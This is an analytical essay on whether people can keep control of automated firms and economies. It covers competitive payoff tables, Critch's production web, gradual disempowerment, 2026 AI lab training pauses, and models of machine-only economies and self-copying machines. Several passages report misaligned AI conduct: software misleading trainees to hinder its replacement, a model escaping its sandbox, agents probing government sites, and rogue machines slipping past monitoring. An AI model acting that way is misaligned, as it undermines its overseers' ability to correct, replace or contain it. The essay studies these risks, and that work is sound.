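Sienicki and Sienicki recommend testing the changeover procedures, maintaining people's expertise, and having fallback systems that would not fail for the same reason as the main one. A second buying agent built on the same model may share the fault that made the firm want to switch off the first.

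The factory could still lose the ability to replace the program with people. There may be nobody left who can teach the trainees. The planning may have become too complex for any number of people to do, and the factory may be unable to simplify it without losing customers. Or the program may be capable enough to interfere with its replacement, for example by giving the trainees misleading figures. The factory may not notice any of this until it tries to switch over, because the program will have kept the presses supplied.

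## Whether competing firms can stop together

If the shelving factory trains its two planners and switches off its program next year, it will still have to compete with firms that keep theirs running. Even if it can operate without the software, it may lose customers to those firms.

Suppose only two firms sell shelves in a region, and each has a person approve every order its software proposes. A firm that drops this approval can quote faster and take customers from the other, but it also pays for mistakes a person would have caught. The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the factory's profit first and its rival's second.

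| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Factory keeps approval | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Factory drops approval | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the rival keeps approval, the factory earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops approval, the factory earns 8 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it. The factory therefore does better without approval whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop approval and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

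Each firm is free to stop at any time, but if the factory alone brought back human approval, its profit would fall from 8 to 5. The firms can restore the result they both prefer only if they stop together.

### What would change the payoffs

The outcome depends on how much the mistakes cost. In the table, dropping approval costs a firm $2 million a year in mistakes. If both firms drop it, neither is faster than the other, so each earns $8 million instead of $10 million. If the mistakes cost $6 million, a firm that dropped approval alone would earn $8 million, and two firms that both dropped it would earn $4 million each. Both would then keep approval out of self-interest.

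Liability can have the same effect when the mistakes harm someone else. Suppose courts make a firm without human approval pay an average of *d* million dollars a year for harm to customers and suppliers. A firm that drops approval alone earns 12 − *d*, which is less than the 10 it would earn if both firms kept approval, provided *d* is above 2. If its rival has already dropped approval, a firm that does the same earns 8 − *d*, which is less than the 5 it would earn by keeping approval only if *d* is above 3. With *d* at 2.5, each firm keeps approval if it expects the other to keep it, and drops it otherwise. The same law could therefore leave one industry with human approval and another without it.

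Customers could also pay extra for goods from a firm that reviews its orders. If that brought in more than $3 million a year, both firms would keep requiring approval. But customers can seldom tell a careful reviewer from one who has 24 seconds for each order, so a firm could collect the premium while its reviewer approves every order.

A regulator can require approval, but then has to catch the firms that ignore the rule. If inspectors catch an offender one year in five, the fine must exceed $15 million to cost the offender more than $3 million a year on average.

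Firms that meet year after year may need no outside help. Say each manager keeps approval until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that breaks ranks earns 12 for one year and 8 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. If it values each year's profit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, keeping approval pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 8δ/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is at least 0.5. Most healthy firms value next year's profit far more highly than that. If the rival takes two years to notice, however, δ has to be at least 0.71, and with 50 firms to watch instead of one, somebody is likely to break ranks unseen. A newcomer to the industry has no shared history to protect. The managers could try to make a formal agreement, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

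### The production web

Both shelf makers in this example still sell to people and pay their owners. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that competition could carry automation much further. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes step by step how his production web might form.

The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers find that it can direct their staff almost without them. Companies that do not use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

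The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without input from outside companies. One of them develops a program that improves the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

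Each company now roughly maximizes production in its own industry, though nobody can determine its exact aims from the software. People receive plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they used to trace transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. The courts offer little help because the main test under US competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and prices have never been lower.

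People eventually agree that the companies are working against human survival. By then, people rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are widespread and well defended. The companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

In Critch's second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose ground. When people ask their governments to shut the production web down, the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, and they do not try.

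This third version is the most relevant to the claim that people can always stop the machines. The governments know about the problem, have legal authority and command armies, but they have no way to stop the companies without also cutting off their own citizens' supplies. The same kind of dependence can trap a single firm.

### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

Critch calls the pattern behind all three versions a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives if different people lead at different moments. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

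Competition also keeps the production web running. If the owner of one automated shelf factory closes it on principle, its customers go to a rival that uses the same software. If one country bans such factories, they open in another. Critch therefore doubts that shutting down or correcting one AI system or one company at a time would be enough. He would also reduce competitive pressure, though he admits that nobody has worked out how much is tolerable in a given industry.

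The idea explains why people may not control an industry even if every firm in it has a working kill switch, but it does not establish how strong the competitive pressure is. In the payoff table, a firm earns an extra $2 million or $3 million by dropping approval, so a liability bill of $4 million would make keeping approval more profitable. Critch's stories assume that no law, customer or agreement ever offsets the gain from dropping it. In 2021, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom of this general kind would end in human extinction this century. In 2024, he estimated about a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI with the same result. Both estimates are personal judgments, not based on data about competing firms.

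### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), objected in the comments under Critch's post. He asked why a company whose software serves its shareholders would end up maximizing production for its own sake. He argued that a firm with well-aligned software would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then give the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its software would work as hard to secure them for people as it does to secure electricity for the factories.

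Critch could answer that companies which reinvest everything will outgrow those that pay their owners. Christiano thought this effect was far too slow. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99 percent of income and a more generous one saves 95 percent, the generous one loses about half of its share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. A simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to saving gives a loss of only about a third, which strengthens his case.

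In Critch's reply, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to make sure it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The board accepts this to keep up with competitors, even if the software warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law, according to Critch.

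He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A program that follows its owners' wishes in 99.99 percent of its decisions will depart from them about 100 times in a million. If the decisions are independent, its chance of never departing from them is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero.

Christiano answered that software that satisfies a board with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a clear example of misalignment. He thought the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that engineers fail to align each system. But he conceded that companies might be content with such software, because it would seem to do a good job and would pass the best audits people could follow. Commercial pressure might therefore not make software safe enough.

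In the payoff table, a shelf maker that drops human approval earns $12 million instead of $10 million if its rival keeps approval, and $8 million instead of $5 million if its rival drops it too. A program that served its owners perfectly would therefore recommend dropping approval at either firm, so Critch is right that good software in every firm does not by itself produce a good result for all of them. But the owners still receive $8 million each. For the companies to end up serving nobody, owners would also have to lose the ability to claim what their companies produce. Critch's reply explains why boards would want to loosen their supervision, but not why they could never tighten it again.

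Perfectly loyal programs might also agree to slow down together. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives would not warn their boards about the danger and negotiate such a deal, since all their owners would gain. The deal would be worth $2 million a year to each shelf maker, but they would need a legal way to make it and a way to check that both sides kept it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a handful of governments could bargain with one another and sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller countries. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. He added that honest AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders what was coming. But he acknowledged that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly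 taking enormous risks.

### Noticing the problem and failing to act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. In its account, all three have served people reasonably well because they need people's work and cooperation, and this need disappears as machines take over the work. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that delegate more, much as in the payoff table.

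They then ask why people would not notice and stop it together. They answer that people would have to use one institution to protect another, and the same pressure weakens them all. For example, voters might ask the state to limit automation, but the companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising against the limit. If the companies win, they have even more to spend next time. The tobacco industry used these methods on both politicians and the public for decades.

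If the state taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, but the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with governments funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

Limits on automation also work poorly if only some countries adopt them. A country that gives up the economic benefits to keep people in charge may fall behind one that does not, and the strongest economies could then belong to the countries where people have the least power. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect mandatory human oversight and similar rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

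The historical examples Kulveit and colleagues give are less one-sided than their conclusion. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades but eventually lost. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023, as governments taxed cigarettes, banned advertising and prohibited smoking in restaurants. Norway has lived partly on oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. People who act early may therefore keep influence they could not win back later. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that in both cases the state still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials.

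Critics, including Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, have also renewed Christiano's objection. Greenblatt doubted that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend, because people would then have capable advisers to warn them and help them organize. Kulveit and colleagues deny that aligning individual systems is enough. Neither side can settle this from experience, since no society has yet relied on such systems to function.

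Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat competitive pressure and coordination failures as amplifiers that make misuse, accidents and loss of control more likely. Their claim is more modest than Critch's, and the shelf makers illustrate it. The shelf makers' rivalry leads them to remove the person who might have caught the faulty steel order, though it does not cause the fault.

### The case that adoption is slow

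All of these arguments depend on the assumptions that firms hand over decisions quickly and that firms lose if they hold back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute both assumptions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because adopting a new method takes much longer than inventing it. Firms have to find out what the method is good for, reorganize their work around it and learn to trust it. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

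Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a machine without approving its every action. Organizations can audit a system, watch it for unusual behavior, restrict its access and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of such control. Firms have a commercial reason to pay for it, since a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

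Self-driving taxis fit this account. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the business the following year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept growing. In the payoff table, the loss from a mistake would be much larger than 2.

A firm has this incentive only for the costs it bears itself. Knight Capital paid for its own runaway trades, but much of the cost of Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown fell on other firms. If dropping human approval leads to mistakes that cost $6 million, and the shelf maker's customers and suppliers bear $4 million of that, the shelf maker counts only the other $2 million and the dilemma returns. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where a mistake is visible and the firm responsible pays for it.

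The evidence on how fast firms adopt these systems is mixed. Anthropic's usage data show agents doing far less in finance and e-commerce than in programming, which supports the view that buying agents are spreading slowly. But Amazon took only about three years to start letting software make its ordering decisions. An economy can adopt a technology slowly while the leading firm in an industry adopts it fast enough to put pressure on the rest. Slow adoption does not change the firms' payoffs, but it gives governments more time to do so.

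### Pauses at AI companies in 2026

AI developers compete harder than most firms, but some still paused work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company paused again from September 20 to October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the second pause to the agents' unexpected behavior on government sites. During that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Vietnamese report *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*, from Báo Quảng Ninh, the company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized actions.

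Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model* reports that no incident prompted the decision. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. It also objects that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the new one. In a repeated game, a rival has little reason to match a pause it cannot verify.

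These pauses are evidence against the strictest reading of the payoff table, in which no firm would ever hold back alone. But they were short, and both companies kept selling their existing models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one-fifteenth of its length. Lifland notes that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the delay was easier for the company to accept because it affected little of the competition.

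A rule that applied to every company would do more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay would be short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei thinks only a law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

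Companies that try to agree among themselves to stop face a legal risk. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for an industrywide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued those companies and Anthropic, alleging an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

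Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the courts accept the subscribers' theory, firms will be free to slow down alone, at a competitive disadvantage, but forbidden to make an agreement that would relieve the pressure. The two shelf makers could each keep human approval, but promising each other to keep it might be illegal. A law requiring both to keep it would avoid this problem.

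A national law does not bind foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this matters less than many people think, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. The United States could probably delay alone for several months without losing its lead, but pausing alone for many years would put its government in the same position as the shelf maker that keeps approval while its rival drops it.

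## Whether human owners and customers keep the final say

Even if competition keeps firms from switching their machines off, people may still control the machines through ownership and spending. Households can stop buying shelves, and the people who own the factory, the mill and the mine can close them or put them to other uses. Economists who argue this way can accept that machines run every step in between, because people still own the inputs and buy the final product.

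The argument relies on two separate powers. Customers can influence production only if they have money to spend, and owners can do so only if they pay attention and someone enforces their rights.

### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines how human owners and customers could gradually lose the final say. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice.

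The company replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, each time because the replacement is more profitable. An investment fund run by software buys its shares. Eventually its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep building mines, railways and factories that served nobody.

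Alexander's smallest example has two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted either product.

Alexander himself doubts that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to earlier ones, so every company should trace back to something a person wanted. Nobody wants a closed loop, so there is no reason to finance one. He also expects people to remain "stockholders of last resort", because even if companies own one another, a person must have put up the first money, but he is less sure of this.

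A loop could still form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 percent above the first's, so each round of updates raised both. Starting from $100, prices would pass $20 million after a little over 50 rounds. But a loop of steel and robots needs ore and electricity, whereas a book's price can rise without anyone buying it.

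Companies could also drift from human wants gradually. Suppose 100 companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each does 99 percent of what the next one wants. If the errors compound, the chain does only about 37 percent of what the customer wanted. But the errors don't have to compound, because a company that receives the wrong steel can complain or change suppliers.

Alexander calls the essay speculation. He expects superintelligent AI to arrive before anyone could build a whole economy of this kind.

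### Murphy's reply

The economist Robert Murphy replied within a month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), which promotes free markets. Murphy first objects that steel and robots cannot reproduce each other forever without losses, because this would violate the laws of thermodynamics. This holds in a closed system, but a mine takes in new ore and outside energy, and forests have kept growing for hundreds of millions of years on sunlight. The objection does show that the loop needs further inputs, which somebody may own.

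Murphy's second objection is that both companies could survive only if steel and robots always had the same value relative to each other, which he says would mean a return of zero, whereas long-term interest rates are normally positive. But a constant price does not imply a zero return. A landlord can earn rent on a house whose price never changes. If a robot always costs 10 tonnes of steel and produces 2 tonnes a year beyond what is needed to cover its wear and tear, its owner earns 20 percent a year.

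Murphy calls these two points "mere quibbles" and bases his argument mainly on ownership. He argues that robots need steel, which comes from iron ore, so if people own the ore, robots cannot multiply without their approval. If people dislike robots filling the solar system, he would assign property rights in space as well.

Readers challenged this in the comments on *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), Murphy's blog post about the article. One asked what would happen if robots ignored human property rights. Murphy answered that a robot might go crazy and kill everyone, but this would not be an ascended economy. His answer is a fair reading of Alexander's main story, which is about trade, but it means Murphy's defense works only while people can enforce their rights.

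The same reader then asked why efficient robots could not buy the land and the ore. Murphy replied that robots belong to someone, so they could act for themselves only if an owner deliberately released them, and that humanity need hardly worry about this. His answer rules out accidental release, but one careless owner could release machines that everybody else would have to live with.

Murphy also argues that the need to make a profit makes every firm depend on its customers. He follows the 19th-century economist Carl Menger, who held that vineyards are expensive because people value wine, not the other way around. A firm that makes things nobody values loses money and closes. This is a good answer to the concern about drift across 100 companies, since each company has to satisfy the next.

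Murphy's argument is a weaker answer to the closed loop, because a customer needs only money. Murphy prefers the word "customers" to "consumers" because charities and churches buy things too, but an automated trucking company can also be a customer. If it pays for batteries, the battery maker passes the profit test. Murphy concludes that machines would control only what they had earned by serving the original human owners. But a machine that had earned enough might no longer need to serve them, just as a person with a fortune can stop working.

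### The owners' share of the steel

Suppose each robot mines ore and turns it into 3 tonnes of steel a year. Building a new robot takes 10 tonnes, and 10 percent of the robots wear out each year. In the first year, 100 robots make 300 tonnes, enough for 30 new robots, while 10 wear out, leaving 120. If the number keeps growing by 20 percent a year, there are about 620 robots after ten years and 9,500 after 25, without any person buying anything.

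So far the robots have paid nothing for the ore. If its human owners take a share *r* of the steel as payment, the stock of robots grows each year by

0.3(1 − *r*) − 0.1.

Growth stops when *r* is two-thirds, and at any higher share the robots wear out faster than the company can replace them. The table shows what the owners of the ore would receive if the company started with 100 robots.

| Owners' share of the steel | Yearly growth in robots | Owners' steel in the first year | Owners' steel 20 years later |
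|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| One-sixth | 15% | 50 tonnes | 818 tonnes |
| One-third | 10% | 100 tonnes | 673 tonnes |
| Two-thirds | 0% | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Nine-tenths | −7% | 270 tonnes | 63 tonnes |

Murphy is therefore right that owners can stop the loop, either by refusing to sell or by charging a high enough price. But they may not want to, because owners who take only a sixth of the steel receive four times as much after 20 years as those who hold growth at zero.

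The owners may also be unable to agree on a price. If nine of them demand two-thirds of the steel and another demands only 10 percent, the robots will mine that owner's ore first and grow by 17 percent a year until that ore runs out. An owner who sells a mine outright is paid once and has no share to raise later.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood describe a similar choice about how to tax AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). As long as people own the machines and spend the income, a government can raise money by taxing consumption. Later, a few owners may have nearly everything they want and reinvest almost all their returns, so a consumption tax would raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI systems at that stage to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later.

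Korinek and Lockwood elsewhere assume that people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption. Under that assumption, people in the steel loop, for example, who discount the future by 5 percent a year should take steel worth 5 percent of the robots each year. A robot is worth 10 tonnes of steel, so they should take half a tonne per robot, or a sixth of its output.

People could consume only a sixth of what an economy produces and still control it, if they had chosen that share and could raise it. They would lose that control if the machines no longer had to pay when people asked for more.

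The owners' share also protects only people who own something. If three families hold all the ore, they can stop the robots, but everyone else has to rely on the families or the government. Korinek and Lockwood see a good case for taxing things nobody can make more of, such as land and perhaps deposits of rare earths, because taxing them does not discourage production. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that governments would have to tax capital directly if AI used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

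### Korinek's machine-only economy

Standard economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, instead describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves or multiply, and that supply labor. A person absorbs food, for example, and a robot absorbs electricity and spare parts. The economy produces

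*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*).

Here *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the amounts of human and machine labor, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ measure how productive each kind is. *T* is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. People absorb *X*ₕ of the output and machines absorb *X*ₘ, so

*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y*.

These equations don't require people to absorb any output. In the steel loop without human owners, *X*ₕ is zero and the machines absorb everything. Korinek therefore concludes that a machine-only economy is feasible. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he asks whether the economy needs human demand and answers "No." He suggests judging how fast such an economy could grow by how long robots and server farms take to double. The steel loop doubles in just under four years.

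This shows that production need not collapse without human buyers, but not that people would let themselves be excluded. Whether they would depends on how machines gain control of resources, which could happen in several ways in Korinek's model. People might give machines property, or machines might accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. Machines could also take resources by manipulation or force, as computer viruses already take computing time without the owner's permission.

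An automated charity that reinvests its income could become more influential than Alexander expected. He imagines a rich donor who sets up such a charity for mathematical research with control of 0.1 percent of the economy, and thinks it would stay unimportant because its influence depends on its share of the money. But if reinvestment made the charity grow by 5 percent a year while everything else grew by 2 percent, it would own half of all wealth after about 240 years. Governments can prevent this with payout rules. US law already requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year.

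In Korinek's model, productive machines can make people better off by producing more than they absorb, but people can be worse off when they compete with machines for whatever is in fixed supply. Suppose a town has 1,000 units of electricity a day. A data center can afford $3 a unit, while households whose members have lost their jobs can afford only $1, so the data center buys all of it. The power station's owners do very well and the households go without heat, even though people own every power station in the country.

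Korinek lists three possible remedies: a guaranteed income that covers basic needs, property that only people may hold, and steering technology in a better direction. The first two would give people who own nothing some of the protection that ownership gives to others.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, also tries to divide US GDP for 2018 between people and machines. He assigns consumption (68 percent of GDP) to people, investment (18 percent) to machines, and government spending (17 percent) to both. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the country imported more than it exported. He thinks the figure for machines is much too low, because firms record most of what their AI systems use as ordinary business costs.

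It is too high in another respect, because investment includes new houses, which people live in. And a shelving factory buys a new press so that it can later sell shelves to people. The 18 percent therefore measures how much the economy invests in equipment and buildings, not how much of it has stopped serving people.

### Whether a machine can be a customer

In *I Shop Therefore I Am*, Riccardo Manzotti (2022), a philosopher at IULM University in Milan, asks whether AI systems could replace people as buyers too. He proposes a parity principle, under which an activity that counts as part of the economy when a person does it should also count when a machine does. An AI system that chooses goods, pays for them and uses them for its own goals would then be an artificial consumer, whether or not it is conscious.

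Manzotti also sets out the main objection, that using something up is not the same as consuming it in the economic sense. Neither a machine that pulverizes pizza nor a glacier that grinds down a mountain is a consumer. Pigs eat feed, but the feed is a cost of producing pork. Consumption seems to require someone whose wish the product satisfies. Manzotti accepts much of this but sets consciousness aside, and defines consumption as using a resource to fulfill an intention that serves no further purpose.

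The robots in the steel loop fail even this looser test, because they use steel only to make robots and robots only to make steel. A machine programmed to collect paintings for their own sake would pass.

Whether people keep control depends more on who provides the money than on this definition. Suppose a government gave 1,000 artificial consumers $10,000 each, so that firms received $10 million in new orders. The orders might create jobs if factories had been idle, but if factories were already busy, the machines would get goods that people would otherwise have bought. In both cases, the government could end the experiment by stopping the payments, unless the machines had property and income of their own.

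### Whether prices weed out self-copying machines

Murphy trusts prices to keep machines working for people. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024) test this in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* with a model in which people own all the firms and electricity and decide how much electricity each machine gets. Each machine's software divides its output between goods for people and copies of itself. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and uses the rest of its output to make goods for people.

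Suppose a machine can make 3 units of output, and each copy of itself uses 1 unit. An efficient machine makes one copy and 2 units of goods. A small copying error creates a rogue machine that makes an average of 1.01 copies and 1.99 units of goods.

If buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs, prices can keep a rogue machine from spreading. Its copies sell for nothing, so its owner has no reason to pay for the electricity to make extra ones. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and the rogues increase by 1 percent per generation. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People still own the electricity, but its price has fallen to zero.

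Ely and Szentes then let buyers observe how many copies a machine's parent made, with a random error of at most *a*. Suppose buyers scrap every copy whose reading is too high to have come from an efficient parent. A rogue that makes *h* copies then leaves, on average,

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *G* gives the probability that the error is no larger than the number in parentheses.

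For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1, with a triangular distribution that makes small errors more likely than large ones. Buyers have a 12.5 percent chance of catching a rogue that makes 1.05 copies, which leaves 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies, so it dies out. They have only a 0.5 percent chance of catching one that makes 1.01 copies, which leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies, so it spreads. As a rogue's excess shrinks, the chance of catching it falls faster than the excess does. Ely and Szentes prove that some sufficiently small deviation always gets through unless monitoring is perfect.

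Their proof doesn't establish how long this takes. In the example, the rogues need about 140 generations to double. If the error is ten times smaller, at most 0.01, even the fastest-spreading rogue needs almost 14,000 generations to double. That is almost 14,000 years for machines that people replace once a year, but only about 38 years for software that copies itself daily. Better monitoring therefore gives people much more time to act, even though it cannot make the efficient outcome stable in the model.

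People could use that time in ways the model leaves out. Its buyers look only at the latest reading, but someone who kept records over 100 generations might notice that one line of machines regularly made slightly too many copies. People in the model also cannot modify the software, but a real firm could reinstall a trusted version if it still had one and knew it was sound.

*The Selfish Machine* objects more generally to comparing AI development with natural selection. People choose which systems to keep and can select for obedience, much as breeders select for tame animals, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favor selfish machines. But the paper accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could become a grave danger. Ely and Szentes describe a similar case, since the machines in it copy their own software.

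### When agents do the shopping

People can also lose some influence as customers while they still own everything. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider agents that choose and buy goods for people. People can't fully specify what they want, so the agents will make mistakes. Some mistakes only leave a household with the wrong goods. But if many agents make similar mistakes, prices also change, and firms start producing what the agents favor instead of what people want.

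In a large market, prices stay accurate if buying agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose agents buy coffee for a million households, and each is equally likely to buy one bag too many or one too few. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 1,000 bags. If all the agents run on one model that buys an extra bag for every tenth household, the total is 100,000 bags too many. Farmers then see strong demand and plant coffee that nobody wanted. A seller that learned to influence the model could create such a bias deliberately.

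Hadfield and Koh cite research in which agents' imperfect choices lower prices enough to leave people better off overall. People can also correct mistakes they notice, such as an agent buying too much coffee, by changing its instructions. They are less likely to notice a slightly bad price. In Anthropic's Project Deal, participants could barely tell a weaker bargaining agent from a better one.

### Whether software can own a company

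US law does not treat software as a person, so a program cannot own a mine in its own name. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that it can get almost the same result through a limited liability company (LLC), which can own property and sign contracts. An LLC's owners, called members, can largely write their own rules for running it. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) describes how to create an LLC that has no members and that only software controls. A founder can adopt rules that bind the company to the decisions of a program, which does not need to be intelligent, and then withdraw.

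This may not work everywhere, because many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and legal scholars disagree about whether a company's own rules can override this. Bayern (2019) thinks the number of members matters little, because a founder could keep one member who is barred by contract from changing the rules, or admit thousands who can act only if they all agree. Since states generally accept the internal rules of companies formed in other states, a single permissive state might be enough. It is less certain how far other countries would tolerate such companies (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016).

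The paperwork that people must still do for an autonomous company gives them little control over its business. *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, from the Institute for Autonomous Companies, points out that someone must sign the formation documents and serve as the registered agent. The agent receives legal papers for the company but does not decide what it buys. Wyoming's 2021 law for organizations like The DAO was written on the assumption that the members who vote are human.

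Removing a company's human members ends the owners' control but not the government's, provided the company's property is somewhere the government can reach. The government can dissolve a company that stops filing reports or paying fees, and a court can seize the company's property to pay its debts.

Customers may keep some control too. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing program with no company behind it, which takes payment in bitcoin and pays anyone who supplies it with computing power. Police could arrest its programmer without stopping it. But if customers stopped using it, it would eventually run out of money for computing power.

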